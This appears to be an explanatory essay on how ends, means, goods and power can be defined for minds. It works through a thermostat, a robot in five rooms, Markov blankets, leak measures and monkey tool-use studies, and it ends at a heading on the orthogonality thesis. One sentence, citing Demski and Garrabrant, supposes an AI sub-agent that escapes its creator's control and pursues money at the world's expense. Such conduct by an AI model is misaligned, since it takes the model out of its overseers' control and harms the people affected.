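# Ends and means in a mind: how they differ, and what follows for goods, agency and power

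## The definitions of end, means, good and power

An end is a state of affairs that someone or something is trying to bring about, and a means is what it uses to do so. Philosophers have mostly used these terms to sort reasons for acting. For example, a person takes medicine for the sake of health, and perhaps wants health for its own sake. But the terms also apply to animals and machines. A good is a state that helps a mind reach its ends later, and power is the ability to reach them. All four words have other uses in ordinary English, so it helps to apply them first to something very simple.

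A thermostat contains a thermometer, a dial set to 20 degrees, and a switch that turns a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. Its end is a room at 20 degrees. Its means is the switch, the only part of it that acts on anything else. The heater, the room and the weather make up its world, which is everything outside the device that it can affect or that can affect it. Although the heater does all the warming, it is part of the world because the device here is only the box on the wall. If we counted the whole heating system as the device, the heater would be one of its means.

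In January a shut window is a good for the thermostat, because it helps the room reach 20 degrees sooner and stay there more easily. If someone turns the dial down to 5 degrees while the room is still warm, an open window becomes better. A full oil tank is also a good, but only while the switch works; if the switch jams in the off position, the oil can't help heat the room. So a good is good relative to some end and some means. The thermostat has the power to hold the room at any temperature between what it would be without heating and the highest the heater can reach, but it can't cool the room in a heatwave. A second switch, wired to an air conditioner, would give it more power.

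"Mind" is used broadly here for any system that takes in information, has ends and selects what it does, whether or not it is conscious, so a thermostat counts. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) similarly defines a mind as a functional system that a brain implements, and a brain as whatever system controls a being. It also allows that an agent's goals may be implicit. A thermostat's end belongs to the person who set the dial, but the device keeps the room near 20 degrees while that person is out, and for now that is enough to call the end the thermostat's too. Whether a thermostat is also an agent, which is a stronger claim, is a separate question.

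### Final and intermediate ends

People have many ends, and these ends form chains. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone wants chocolate. The supermarket has some, and driving there requires the car keys, so the shopper pockets them. The shopper then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, takes the keys out again and phones for a chocolate pizza.

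Eating chocolate is the final end, which the shopper wants for itself. Being at the supermarket, being in the car and having the keys are intermediate ends, which the shopper wants only because each leads to the next. The means are the hand that picks up the keys and the voice that orders the pizza. Having the keys was a good as long as there was chocolate to drive to. It stopped being one when the earthquake struck, and the later radio report changed only what the shopper believed. Yudkowsky uses a second case to show how intermediate ends depend on belief. A woman is ill with pneumonia, and her sibling wants to give her penicillin. If the sibling came to think that penicillin caused pneumonia, they would no longer want to give it to her but would still want to save her. The shopper kept much of their power after the earthquake, because a telephone and some money gave them another way to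 the same end.

Georg Henrik von Wright's chapter *The Good of Man*, from *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), is a standard source for the distinction between intermediate and ultimate ends. It defines an end of action as anything for the sake of which someone acts. An end is intermediate if the person wants it for the sake of a further end, and ultimate (or "final") if not. To find the ultimate end, one keeps asking the person "why?" and takes the last answer they can give, provided the answers are reasons and not causal explanations. This method works fairly well for people, but not for systems such as thermostats, which can't give reasons.

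The same state of affairs can be a final end for one person and an intermediate end for another. In von Wright's examples, a master looks after his servants' welfare because healthy servants work better, while a king works for his subjects' happiness and wants nothing further from it. The same thing can also be both kinds of end for one person. Aristotle, as von Wright reads him, held that people choose pleasure and honour for their own sake and sometimes for the sake of something else, and that happiness alone is always a final end.

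*Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as a set of world states that an agent desires to achieve by its own action. This excludes the wish for a sunny day, which no action of the agent's can bring about. It also excludes open-ended improvement, such as getting more and more of something, because the agent never reaches a point at which it has finished. The definition of an end used here is looser in one respect, because the mind has to be trying but success need not be possible. A prisoner who pulls at a door that will never give has escape as an end, but lacks the power to achieve it.

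### Three things called "means"

In the chocolate story, the drive to the shop, the car and the shopper's hands could all be called means in ordinary English, but they are different sorts of thing. The drive is a step, an action that serves an end. The car is a tool, a part of the world that the shopper uses. The hands are effectors, the parts of a mind that act on its world. "Mind" here names the whole system that takes in information and acts, so it includes a person's hands, just as a thermostat includes its switch. From here on, "means" refers only to effectors unless otherwise stated.

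Most philosophical writing uses "means" to refer to steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) does too. In its opening example, a woman called Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may simply enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case eating them is a means to an end. To be useful to her, an assistant needs to know which is true, because in the second case it should look for a healthier ice cream. Alice uses the same effectors in both cases, her hand and her fork, but eating the vegetables is something she does for its own sake in the first and a step in the second.

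Even the step sense of "means" is not sharply defined. In another chapter, *Good and Action*, von Wright separates a way of doing something from a means to it. Turning the key is a way of unlocking a door, because the turning counts as unlocking only if the door ends up unlocked. Opening a window is a means to cooling a room, because opening it causes the room to cool. Von Wright concedes that ordinary language does not keep the two apart. Saint-Andre (2022) points out in *Means and Ends* that Aristotle's phrase for what translators call "means" is literally "things toward the end", and such things can be parts of the end. On this view, a good marriage is part of a flourishing life, not merely a step toward one.

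Economists of the Austrian school define means with tools in mind. According to Ludwig von Mises, in *Human Action* (1949), the universe contains only things, and a thing becomes a means when someone plans to use it for an end and does use it. Being a means is therefore a relation between a thing and an action, and *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) expresses it that way in logical notation. An effector is different, because a person's hands are still theirs when they are asleep and not using them.

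This report prefers the effector sense because of that stability. Steps change with every plan and tools come and go, but an observer can often identify a creature's limbs, or a machine's motors, before knowing what it is after. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 artificial intelligence textbook, quoted in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. The 2003 edition, as quoted in Sotala, Alex_Altair and Bloom's encyclopedia entry on rational agents, uses "actuators" instead. Calling these parts a mind's "means" is a stipulation, and a reader who finds it unnatural can substitute "effectors" throughout without changing the meaning.

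### Aristotle and Hobbes

The distinction between the end and the part that moves is much older than the textbook. In Book III, chapter 10 of *On the Soul (de anima)*, Aristotle asks what makes an animal go from one place to another, and finds three factors: what originates the movement, the instrument it uses, and what moves as a result, which is the animal. The first factor has two parts, the object of desire and the desire itself, or appetite. The object starts the movement without itself moving, because the animal grasps it in thought or imagination. It stirs the appetite, which in turn moves the animal. The instrument that appetite uses is "no longer psychical but bodily", and Aristotle compares its working to a ball-and-socket joint, where one part stays at rest while the other turns.

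When a dog trots across a yard to its dinner, eating the dinner is the object of desire, and so the end. Hunger is the appetite, and the legs and their joints are the instrument, or means. Aristotle was explaining locomotion, so what moves in his account is the animal's own body, whereas a thermostat stays on its wall and its effects are entirely in the room. He also requires that the object be something that action can bring into being. The English translation uses "means" in a second sense a few lines earlier in the same chapter, where the mind "which calculates means to an end" is calculating steps rather than bodily instruments.

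Aristotle calls the object of desire a good, real or apparent. Thomas Hobbes still uses the word this way when he defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good" (*Leviathan*, 1651, "Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness"). In the terms above, Hobbes's "apparent Good" is an end, because it is what the man is after, whether or not he is right to pursue it. Hobbes's "means" includes more than effectors. He divides power into natural power, meaning outstanding faculties of body or mind such as strength, prudence and eloquence, and instrumental power, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people acquire through their faculties or by luck and which help them acquire more.

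Hobbes's definition therefore matches the present terms only roughly. Strength belongs to the means, and having riches or friends is a good. Prudence is neither, since it is how well a mind selects what to do. It is also more convenient to define power as how much a man's means and goods allow him to achieve, rather than as the things he has, as Hobbes does. A strong man locked in a cell is as strong as before, but he can achieve less. Hobbes's definition still has the features that matter most for measuring power, since it concerns the future and leaves open which end the man will turn out to have.

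### States, actions, policies and rewards

Measuring goods and power requires a more exact model of a mind in its world, usually a Markov decision process. This model divides time into separate turns. At each turn the world is in some state, a description of the situation complete enough to determine what can happen next and how likely it is. The agent takes one of the actions available to it, and the world moves to a new state, possibly partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over several actions, for every state. "If the room is below 20 degrees, switch on; otherwise switch off" is a complete policy for the thermostat.

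Marklund and colleagues express what a person wants for its own sake as a reward, a number attached to a state. The number is a score in the description and doesn't imply that anyone hands anything over or feels pleasure. A simple end has a reward of 1 in the states where the mind has achieved it and 0 in all others. For an open-ended aim, the reward is higher in states with more of what the mind wants.

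Discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each turn of waiting. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 next turn, 0.81 the turn after, and about 0.35 ten turns away. Discounting may express impatience or risk. If every turn carries a one-in-ten chance that everything stops, the chance of getting through one turn is 0.9, and the chance of getting through two is 0.81.

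The value of a state is then the most discounted reward that an agent starting there can expect, if it follows the best policy available:

V(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the starting state, r₀ is the reward in that state, r₁ is the reward one turn later, and so on. Reward is what a state gives in itself, while value also counts everything the state can lead to. Having car keys in one's pocket gives no reward, but on most days it has considerable value for someone who wants chocolate from the shop.

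### A robot and five places

The numbers below come from one small example. A robot on wheels stands in a hall with two one-way doors. One leads to room A and the other to a workshop, where a machine fits the robot with a gripper as soon as it arrives. Two more one-way doors lead out of the workshop, one to room B and one to room C, and the robot can open them only with the gripper. Rooms A, B and C have no exits.

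The world thus has five states: hall, workshop, A, B and C. The workshop state includes having the gripper on, because the robot never spends a whole turn there without it. The robot has two actions in the hall, going to A or going to the workshop, and two in the workshop, going to B or going to C. Each action takes one turn and always succeeds, and the robot cannot wait. The run ends when the robot enters A, B or C.

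The robot's end is to reach one of those three rooms, and which one varies from case to case. That room has a reward of 1, and every other state has 0. One possible policy is "From the hall go to the workshop, and from the workshop go to B". A robot whose end was A would do badly if it followed this policy. The discount factor can stay as γ for now.

The robot's means change along the way. In the hall, it has only its wheels. The gripper is still an object on a bench in another room, part of the world like the doors and walls, but a turn later it may be one of the robot's effectors.

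## How to pick out a mind's means

A mind's means, or effectors, are the variables that it sets, and it changes the world only through them. To find them, an observer lists the things that can vary, draws a boundary around the mind, looks inside it for variables that fit this description, and then checks those variables by changing them. The observer doesn't need to know the mind's ends.

For the thermostat, the list includes the dial, the thermometer reading, the position of the switch, the heater, the window, the weather and the room temperature. The line goes around the box on the wall, so the dial, the thermometer and the switch are inside it. A person sets the dial, and the room determines the thermometer reading. The box itself sets only the position of the switch.

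Two experiments can confirm this. First, the observer moves the switch by hand to see whether it warms the room. Then the observer tapes the switch in place and changes everything else in the box, for example by turning the dial or holding a warm finger to the thermometer. If the room's temperature no longer responds, the box affects the room only through the switch. If it still responds, the box has another effector that the observer missed.

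Watching without interfering is less reliable. A lamp on the box might light up whenever the heater is on, but unscrewing the bulb won't cool the room. A smoke alarm's siren is an effector even if it stays silent for ten years. The word "alone" can't be applied strictly, because the electronics in the box also give off a little heat, so the observer has to decide how small an effect to ignore.

### Commands, effectors and their effects

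The textbook definition of an agent includes sensors and effectors but doesn't explain how to find them. *Formalizing Properties of Agents* (Goodwin, 1993) gives a more detailed model, meant to cover robots, thermostats and programs. In this model, an agent consists of a controller and a mechanism made up of sensors and effectors. Goodwin asks the reader to imagine being the controller, sitting at a panel of lights and buttons. The lights are the controller's only information about the outside, and each combination of buttons is a command.

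Goodwin separates a command from an interaction, which is the mechanism's resulting influence on the environment. The command to lift an arm has a different result if the motor's fuse has burnt out. Different commands can also have the same result, since a block moves the same way whether the left or the right hand pushes it with the same force. The effector is what lies between the command and the interaction. An arm with a burnt fuse is a broken effector, like a paralysed hand, and adds nothing to what the agent can do until someone replaces the fuse.

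Goodwin proposes separating agent from environment by what was there first. The environment is everything that existed before anyone built the agent, and the agent is everything they added. This works well for a robot delivered to a finished building, but not for an animal, which nobody builds, or for a thermostat delivered together with the heater. Goodwin also asks whether a piece that breaks off a robot is still part of the agent, and treats such questions as mostly academic. They matter a great deal for a robot that can pick up new parts.

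### Markov blankets

A more ambitious approach looks for the line in the statistics of the system. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, in the sense that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, then

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

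The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on networks in which arrows run between variables. A variable's blanket contains its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows to), and its co-parents (the other parents of those children). Co-parents matter because someone who sees an effect and rules out one cause learns something about the others.

In *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston argued that living things have Markov blankets and that their internal states appear to model the world and act on it. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides the blanket into sensory and active states. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states, but internal states don't influence sensory states. Internal states influence active states, which influence external states, but external states don't influence active states.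 In the thermostat, the thermometer reading is a sensory state and the switch is an active state.

Active states are the part of the blanket that matters for finding means, and *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) identifies them with an organism's effectors. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) places a bacterium's flagella, the whip-like threads it swims with, in the blanket along with the cell membrane. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) describes the blanket as a boundary in the space of possible states, which only sometimes coincides with a physical boundary such as a cell wall. A surgeon's remote-controlled instrument could therefore be an active state even if it were in another city.

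Friston's 2013 paper includes a simulation that seems to show a Markov blanket forming by itself. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues describe how it works in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Particles drift through a viscous fluid and affect one another over short distances. At the end of the run, Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, labelled the eight most densely connected ones "internal", and traced their parents, children and co-parents. The resulting blanket surrounded the internal particles like a membrane.

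Bruineberg and colleagues object that someone has to choose the internal states before the method can start, so it doesn't discover the line between inside and outside. Choosing a different variable in the same network gives a different blanket. They also ask why the simulation counted electrochemical influences between particles but not mechanical ones, and point out that a shell of neighbours is unsurprising when forces are short-range.

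Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows how this affects effectors. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each excite spinal neurons that make the patient's leg kick. If the brain's command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is a co-parent, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. We could instead treat the spinal neurons as internal and the leg's movement as the active state. But somebody else might kick the leg, and then that kick is a co-parent and part of the blanket. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes the patient's own contribution from someone else's. There is also no obvious place to stop, since we can usually find another cause between a cause and its effect.

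Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that a feature of a model should not be treated as a feature of the world. But they see a continuum between the two readings of a Markov blanket, where Bruineberg and colleagues see a sharp distinction. Even on that view, a blanket is more useful for checking a proposed boundary than for finding one. The rule that external states never influence active states is also too strict for most bodies, because one person can grab another's hand.

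Researchers who use Markov blankets have drawn a person's boundary in very different places. Jakob Hohwy, whom Andy Clark quotes in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, says the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord. On this view, the hand is part of the world, and the person's means would be nerve signals. Clark replies that an agent can have more than one boundary, and that its boundaries can change.

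Movement causes a further difficulty, which Abram Demski describes in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* and credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose each variable describes one small region of space at one time. After its first turn, the robot from the earlier example is in either room A or the workshop, depending on what it chose, so no fixed set of regions is its boundary in both cases. Demski later accepted that the argument assumes a blanket has to fit neatly into a causal network. A blanket defined only by statistical independence might be able to move with the robot.

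### Measuring leaks

Since few boundaries are perfect, it helps to measure how much gets past them. Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, divides the world into four parts: the viscera V, which are the inside of a living system; the active boundary A, which the viscera mostly control; the passive boundary P, which the environment mostly controls; and the environment E. The active boundary corresponds to the system's effectors. Critch then defines two kinds of leak, using mutual information, which is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. With a prime marking the next turn,

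infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Infiltration measures how much knowing the environment's state improves a prediction of the system's next state made from the system's own present state. Exfiltration measures how much knowing the system's state improves a prediction of the environment's next state made from the environment's present state, and it is the more useful measure for finding missed effectors. Either can be averaged over time or taken at the step where it is highest.

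Suppose the robot is in the hall, and its end is equally likely to be room B or room C. It rolls to the workshop either way, so its wheels don't show which room is its end. But the robot also has a status lamp that glows green for B and red for C, and a caretaker writes the colour in a notebook. If the observer has listed only the wheels as effectors, the notebook contains one bit of information about the inside of the robot, and exfiltration for that turn is 1. If the observer adds the lamp to the list, exfiltration falls to 0. The lamp is a means in the present sense because the robot sets it and it changes the world, even if it doesn't help the robot reach either room.

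The measure has two weaknesses. First, some features have no clear owner, such as the position of two hands in a handshake. Critch suggests using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit, to assign each feature to the side that controls it more. Second, the measure depends on what tends to happen, which is why the procedure ends with an experiment. A thermostat with a hidden second switch that trips only below minus 10 would show no leak in a mild climate, but an observer who put ice on the thermometer might find the switch in minutes.

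### Agents made of the same stuff as their world

All these methods start from a division between an inside and an outside, but there may be no natural one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so it is clear which buttons are his effectors. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kinds of parts, she can alter herself, and she has no well-defined channels for input and output.

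Much of the theory of rational agents is about Alexei. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in. No computer could run AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among those the first can consider, so proofs that assume it is don't apply.

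Copies also make it hard to count a mind's effectors. Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and note that whether a robot thinks it controls one body or both may depend on where it draws the boundary around itself. Suppose each robot stands in its own copy of the five-place building. Changing the program changes how both sets of wheels move, while changing the motor signals in one robot affects only that robot's wheels. So if the mind is the shared program, it has two sets of wheels, but if it is a single machine, it has one.

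Each experiment gave a definite answer once it was clear what counted as the mind. So where to draw the line around a mind is partly a choice, but once the line is drawn, it is a matter of fact which variables pass the test. Some lines are much worse than others. For example, a line around the left half of a robot would leak at every cable. An observer should pick a line that leaks little and suits the question, say what it is, and keep to it until something in the world gives a reason to move it. The choice affects the list of effectors, and may also affect whether the thing counts as an agent.

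### Means as actions that make the end likelier

Philosophers who use "means" for steps would avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) allows a step to serve an end by causing it, by forming part of it, by meeting a precondition for it, or by preventing something that would prevent it. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, offers an exact version: an action is a means to an end if it raises the probability of the end above what it would be if the agent did the worst thing available. The more an end matters, the more reason there is to take such a step:

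w = g × (Pr(e | a) − Pr(e | u))

Here g is the weight of the end e, a is the action, u is the available action that makes e least likely, and w is the weight of the reason to do a.

Suppose the robot is in the hall and its end is room B. Going to room A gives it no chance of reaching B. If it will go on to B from the workshop, entering the workshop raises the probability of reaching B from 0 to 1, so w equals g. If it will toss a coin in the workshop to decide whether to go on to B, w is half of g. If it is certain to go to C instead, entering the workshop isn't a means to B at all, because Bedke treats what the agent will do later as given. We could still list "go to the workshop and then to B" as a single action, and that would count as a means.

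Bedke arrives at this baseline by rejecting others. One compares an action with the average of its alternatives. Suppose someone has a 0.75 chance of finishing a paper at home, 0.5 in the park and 0.25 at the cinema. Going to the park is no better than the average of the other two, so it isn't a means. But if the chance at home drops to 0.74, going to the park becomes a means, although the chance of finishing there hasn't changed. Another option is to count any action that gives the end some positive probability, but then even the action least likely to achieve the end would usually qualify.

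The action must also make the end more likely, not merely be a sign that it is likely. Bedke discusses a boxer who makes a small movement before every punch. The movement is good evidence that a punch is coming, but like the lamp on the thermostat, it does nothing to cause what follows. Bedke doesn't require that an action be likely to play a part in the outcome. In one example, a defender has already fired an interceptor at a warhead, with an even chance of hitting it. A second interceptor would raise the chance of stopping the warhead to 0.75, and an electromagnetic pulse would raise it to 0.7. The pulse has a 0.4 chance of being what stops the warhead, while the second interceptor has only a 0.25 chance because it matters only if the first misses. Bedke still prefers the second interceptor, which seems right if the defender wants the warhead stopped and doesn't care how.

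The account gives odd results in the robot example. If someone locks the door to room A, going to the workshop is the robot's only available action. It is therefore also the worst one, so it no longer raises the probability of B above the baseline. On this account it stops being a means to B, even though it is still the only way to B. Bedke recognises that the account depends on which actions are available, admits to being conflicted about this, and calls the rule that any positive probability is enough a close second.

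Unlike a list of effectors, Bedke's account measures how useful a step is, which is its greatest advantage. But it can't identify a means until someone has specified the end, so it doesn't help us work out what the parts of an unfamiliar creature are for. To apply it, we also need to know already which actions are available. Bedke considers a golfer who gets a hole in one with a lucky slice, and says that slicing the ball in exactly that way wasn't an option for her because she lacks the control. What an agent can control depends on its effectors, so the account implicitly relies on something like them.

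### Means as things in use

On Mises's view, by contrast, a means is a thing in use. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026), in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, write this as a relation, Use(α, x), which holds when action α uses thing x. Their formal language has categories for actors, actions, ends, things and times, but none for means.

They also leave out some things that we need in order to act. Air is indispensable, but people normally take it as given, so it is a "general condition" of action. One of their axioms requires that whenever an actor uses a thing, the actor forgoes some other available use of it. Robinson Crusoe's boat qualifies even if it is good only for deep-sea fishing, because going out today means giving up some other chance to take it out. The robot's gripper qualifies because using it to reach B means not using it to reach C. If someone bricked up room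 C, the gripper would have no other use, and the robot can't wait, so it couldn't save the gripper for later. The axiom would then rule out the robot's using the gripper at all. That may suit a theory of economic choice, but the gripper would still open the door to B as well as before.

Mises's view has the advantage of including the actor's beliefs. A sick man who carries a useless charm to get better is using it as a means in Mises's sense, which explains why he is careful not to lose it. On Bedke's account, carrying the charm isn't a means, because it doesn't make recovery more likely. But Mises's relation holds equally between an action and a hand, a hammer or a nail, so it can't be used to draw the boundary between a person and the world.

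### The gripper, the rake and other hard cases

While the gripper lies on the bench, no command from the robot can open or close it, so it fails the test for an effector. Once the robot has fitted the gripper, it can set it directly, and the gripper passes, provided the robot's controller has commands for one. In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) argue that machines are typically like this. Their designers decide in advance what will count as an input or output, even when the machine can change some of its own parts. Living bodies are less predictable. Beaulieu and Kriegman describe how the cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew metal circuits in a solution and gave more current to those that responded usefully to sound. The circuits became sensitive to vibration, though nobody had designed a part for that purpose. An observer may therefore have to repeat the procedure as an animal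 grows.

On Bedke's account, only actions can be means, so the gripper itself is not a means, but getting it and using it are both means to B. For Mises, the gripper becomes a means when the robot employs it, if we allow that a robot acts. The formal version counts slightly more things as means. It defines use without reference to a time or an actor, so the gripper is a means if it figures in any action in the model, even while it is still on the bench.

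A rake differs from the gripper because a person can move it only by moving a hand. If an observer draws the line at the skin, the hand is the effector and the rake is a tool. The observer could instead draw the line around the person and the rake together, so that the mind meets the world at the rake's teeth. But the line would then have to move every time the person put the rake down, and the observer gains little from that when the job takes a minute.

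In 1996 Atsushi Iriki, Michio Tanaka and Yoshiaki Iwamura looked for signs that the brain itself moves the line. They trained macaques to use a rake to pull in food that was out of reach, and recorded from single neurons in an area of the parietal cortex that combines touch and vision. Some of these neurons responded both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. After a monkey had used the rake for a few minutes, the region in which such a neuron responded to visible objects stretched to include the length of the rake. The region did not stretch when the monkey only held the rake.

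Many people have taken this to mean that the monkey's brain treated the rake as part of its body. Nicholas Holmes and Charles Spence were among those who doubted it. A monkey about to rake in food is also paying attention to the far end of the rake and getting ready to move, and either could explain why the neurons responded there. In 2012 Holmes reanalysed seven experiments on people and found that using a tool doesn't literally extend the space that the brain treats as near the hand, though he warned that the effects were small and the experiments had little statistical power. Even if the monkey's brain did treat the rake as part of its body, the experiment only shows what the neurons respond to, and the rake still depends on the hand as much as before.

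Money is easier to classify. A person can spend it only by handing over coins, pressing keys or giving instructions, so it is a tool, and having it is a good. Earning money may be a means in Bedke's sense. Money itself should become a means in Mises's sense when somebody spends it, although Komendarczyk and colleagues leave money and exchange for later work.

An employee also does things that the employer wants done, but has a mind of their own and can refuse. The employer's effectors are the voice that gives the order and the hand that signs the contract. If the mind in question is the whole firm, the employee's hands are among its effectors. On Bedke's account, hiring someone can be a means in the ordinary way. In the formal version of Mises, actors and things belong to separate categories, so an employer can't "use" an employee unless the model also lists the employee's labour as a thing.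 Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar division that can arise inside a single agent. An agent that wants to save the world might create a sub-agent to make money, then lose control of the sub-agent, which pursues money at the world's expense.

For a program that calls other software, the answer depends heavily on where the line is drawn. Many AI agents consist of a language model, which produces text, and a surrounding program that runs any commands in the text. If the line goes around only the model, the model's only effector is its text output, and the surrounding program is part of the world. If the line goes around both, the effectors are the channels through which the program can send messages, change files or make payments. In either case, an outside search engine is a tool, and calling it is a step. If the owner of a payment service withdraws the agent's permission, the agent can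 still send the command, but nothing happens, as with the burnt fuse.

Actions on oneself are the hardest case for the effector definition. Someone who takes a sleeping pill first acts on the world with a hand, and the pill then acts on them. But a student who turns their attention from a noise in the street back to a book may not move at all. On Bedke's account, this is clearly a means to understanding the book, because it makes understanding more likely. On the effector definition, no effector is involved, since nothing outside the student has changed. The most natural way to include it is to draw a narrower boundary around whatever part of the student directs attention, and to treat the rest of the student's mind as that part's world. The same attention is then an internal process of the student and an effector of that part, so anyone who calls it a means has to specify whether it is the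 student's or the part's.

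## How to check that the ends are distinct from the means

An observer who has found the robot's wheels still doesn't know which room it is trying to reach. The robot's movement alone doesn't show this either. If a thing's end were simply whatever it did, a robot rolling towards room A would have the end of rolling towards room A, and no robot could ever fail. Even a stone would have the end of lying where it lies. The ideas of a good and of power would become useless too, since nothing can help or hinder a mind that always succeeds. An observer therefore has reason to check that a mind's ends are distinct from its means before calling anything good for it.

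"Distinct" could mean any of four things here:

1. The concepts differ. Calling something an end says something different about it from calling it a means.
2. Ends and means play different causal roles. The end helps determine how the mind sets its effectors, and the effectors change the world.
3. Ends and means sit in separable parts, so that someone could alter the part that holds the end and leave everything else as it was.
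4. Ends and means combine freely. Any end could go with any effectors, or with any level of intelligence.

A reader can easily refute one of these claims and think they have refuted another. The concepts can differ even when one thing falls under both, just as "parent" and "teacher" are different concepts although one person can be both. A single part can also play two causal roles. Free combination doesn't require separable parts, because an engineer could build a new machine for every end even if nobody could convert one machine into another.

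### The swap test

The most direct check is to change the mind's effectors while keeping its end fixed, then restore the old effectors and change the end. If ends and means play different causal roles, new effectors should change how the mind pursues the same state of affairs, and a new end should change which state of affairs it pursues while each effector works as before.

Suppose the robot's end is room B, and an engineer replaces its wheels with legs. It walks to the workshop, where the machine fits the gripper, and then walks on to B. The engineer then puts the wheels back and changes the end to room C. The robot rolls to the workshop and on to C, and a given command to the motors still moves it exactly as far as before. An observer who watched only the trip to the workshop would have missed the change of end, because such a change is visible only when the mind faces a choice that the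 two ends would settle differently.

Two equations express the difference in role:

a = π(e, o)

s′ = T(s, a)

Here e is the end, o is what the mind picks up through its sensors, and a is how it sets its effectors. π is how it selects a, s is the present state of the world, and T gives the next state, s′. The end appears only in the equation for a. Having B as its end doesn't make the robot's wheels carry it any further. So changing the end changes e but not T, while changing the effectors changes T and the list of possible settings but not e. The end can sometimes affect the world without going through the wheels, for example if a caretaker read the robot's memory and locked the door to whichever room it was trying to reach.

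Some machines fail the test. Imagine a clockwork car that runs forward two metres, turns left and stops, and that has always stopped in room B. With larger wheels, it hits a wall every time. Nothing in the car adjusts to get it to B, so there is no reason to say that B was its end. But a person with a new artificial hand may also fumble for weeks, so the observer has to allow time for practice.

A thermostat passes this check because its end and its means can each change without the other. With a new switch, the room still settles at 20 degrees, and with the dial at 15, the old switch holds the room at 15. Passing doesn't prove that the end and the means are in separate parts, as a simpler device shows. Many electric kettles contain a small metal disc that snaps into a different shape when steam heats it, which cuts off the current. The disc serves as thermometer, dial and switch. Its end,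 in the broad sense that applies to thermostats, is for the heating to stop once the water boils, and no one can remove the part that sets this end without also removing the switch. Yet the two roles are still distinct. The disc's alloy and curvature fix the temperature at which it snaps, and they stay the same each time the kettle is used. The disc breaks the circuit by its position at a given moment. If a manufacturer pressed the disc into a different curve, it would snap at a different temperature but still break the circuit in the same way.

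### Monkeys with two kinds of pliers

Experimenters can't directly adjust a setting inside an animal, but they can train it to achieve the same result with opposite movements. In 2008 Maria Alessandra Umiltà and colleagues trained southern pig-tailed macaques to use two kinds of pliers. Ordinary pliers closed when the monkey squeezed its hand, and reversed pliers closed when it opened its hand. With both kinds, the monkey was trying to close the jaws on an object.

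The researchers recorded from single neurons in area F1, the primary motor cortex, which is closely involved in carrying out movements. According to *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, a review of research on tool use, they found two distinct groups. Some neurons responded to the closing of the jaws with either tool, and others responded to what the hand was doing. If every neuron had followed the hand, F1 would have shown no sign of a goal apart from the movement. The experiment suggests that the goal and the movement involve different neurons, but it doesn't suggest that they involve different brain regions, since both groups were in F1.

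Other recordings come from area F5, a neighbouring part of the motor system. *Grasping actions and social interaction*, a review of the monkey's grasping circuits, describes neurons there that fire whether the animal grasps something with its right hand, left hand or mouth. They typically don't fire when it makes similar finger movements for another purpose, such as scratching. These recordings apply the swap test to real body parts. But the separation of ends from means is incomplete, because many F5 neurons are also specific to one kind of grip, such as a pinch between finger and thumb.

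Experimenters can also do the opposite, keeping the movement the same and changing the goal. In *Selectivity for grip type and action goal in macaque inferior parietal*, Bonini, Ugolotti Serventi and colleagues (2012) trained three monkeys to grasp an object either to eat it or to place it somewhere, with a cue indicating which. The shape of the target determined the grip, so the researchers could vary the grip and the purpose separately. They recorded 173 neurons in parietal and premotor cortex and found that the neurons' activity reflected first the grip and then the purpose.

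All this is fairly good but limited evidence that goals and movements have different causal roles in a monkey. The "goal" in these experiments is only a second or so ahead and is usually an intermediate end. The pliers experiment gives no evidence about where in the brain a monkey's interest in food resides. The experimenters also recorded neurons without altering them, which makes it easier to show what the neurons respond to than what the neurons cause.

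Even neurons that respond to the same goal across different tools may also depend to some extent on the hand or tool used. *Responses of mirror neurons in area F5 to hand and tool grasping* reports that when monkeys watched an action, virtually all the neurons that responded to a hand grasping also responded to pliers grasping, but more weakly and later. The response depended on how much the action looked like one the monkey's own hand would make.

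### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

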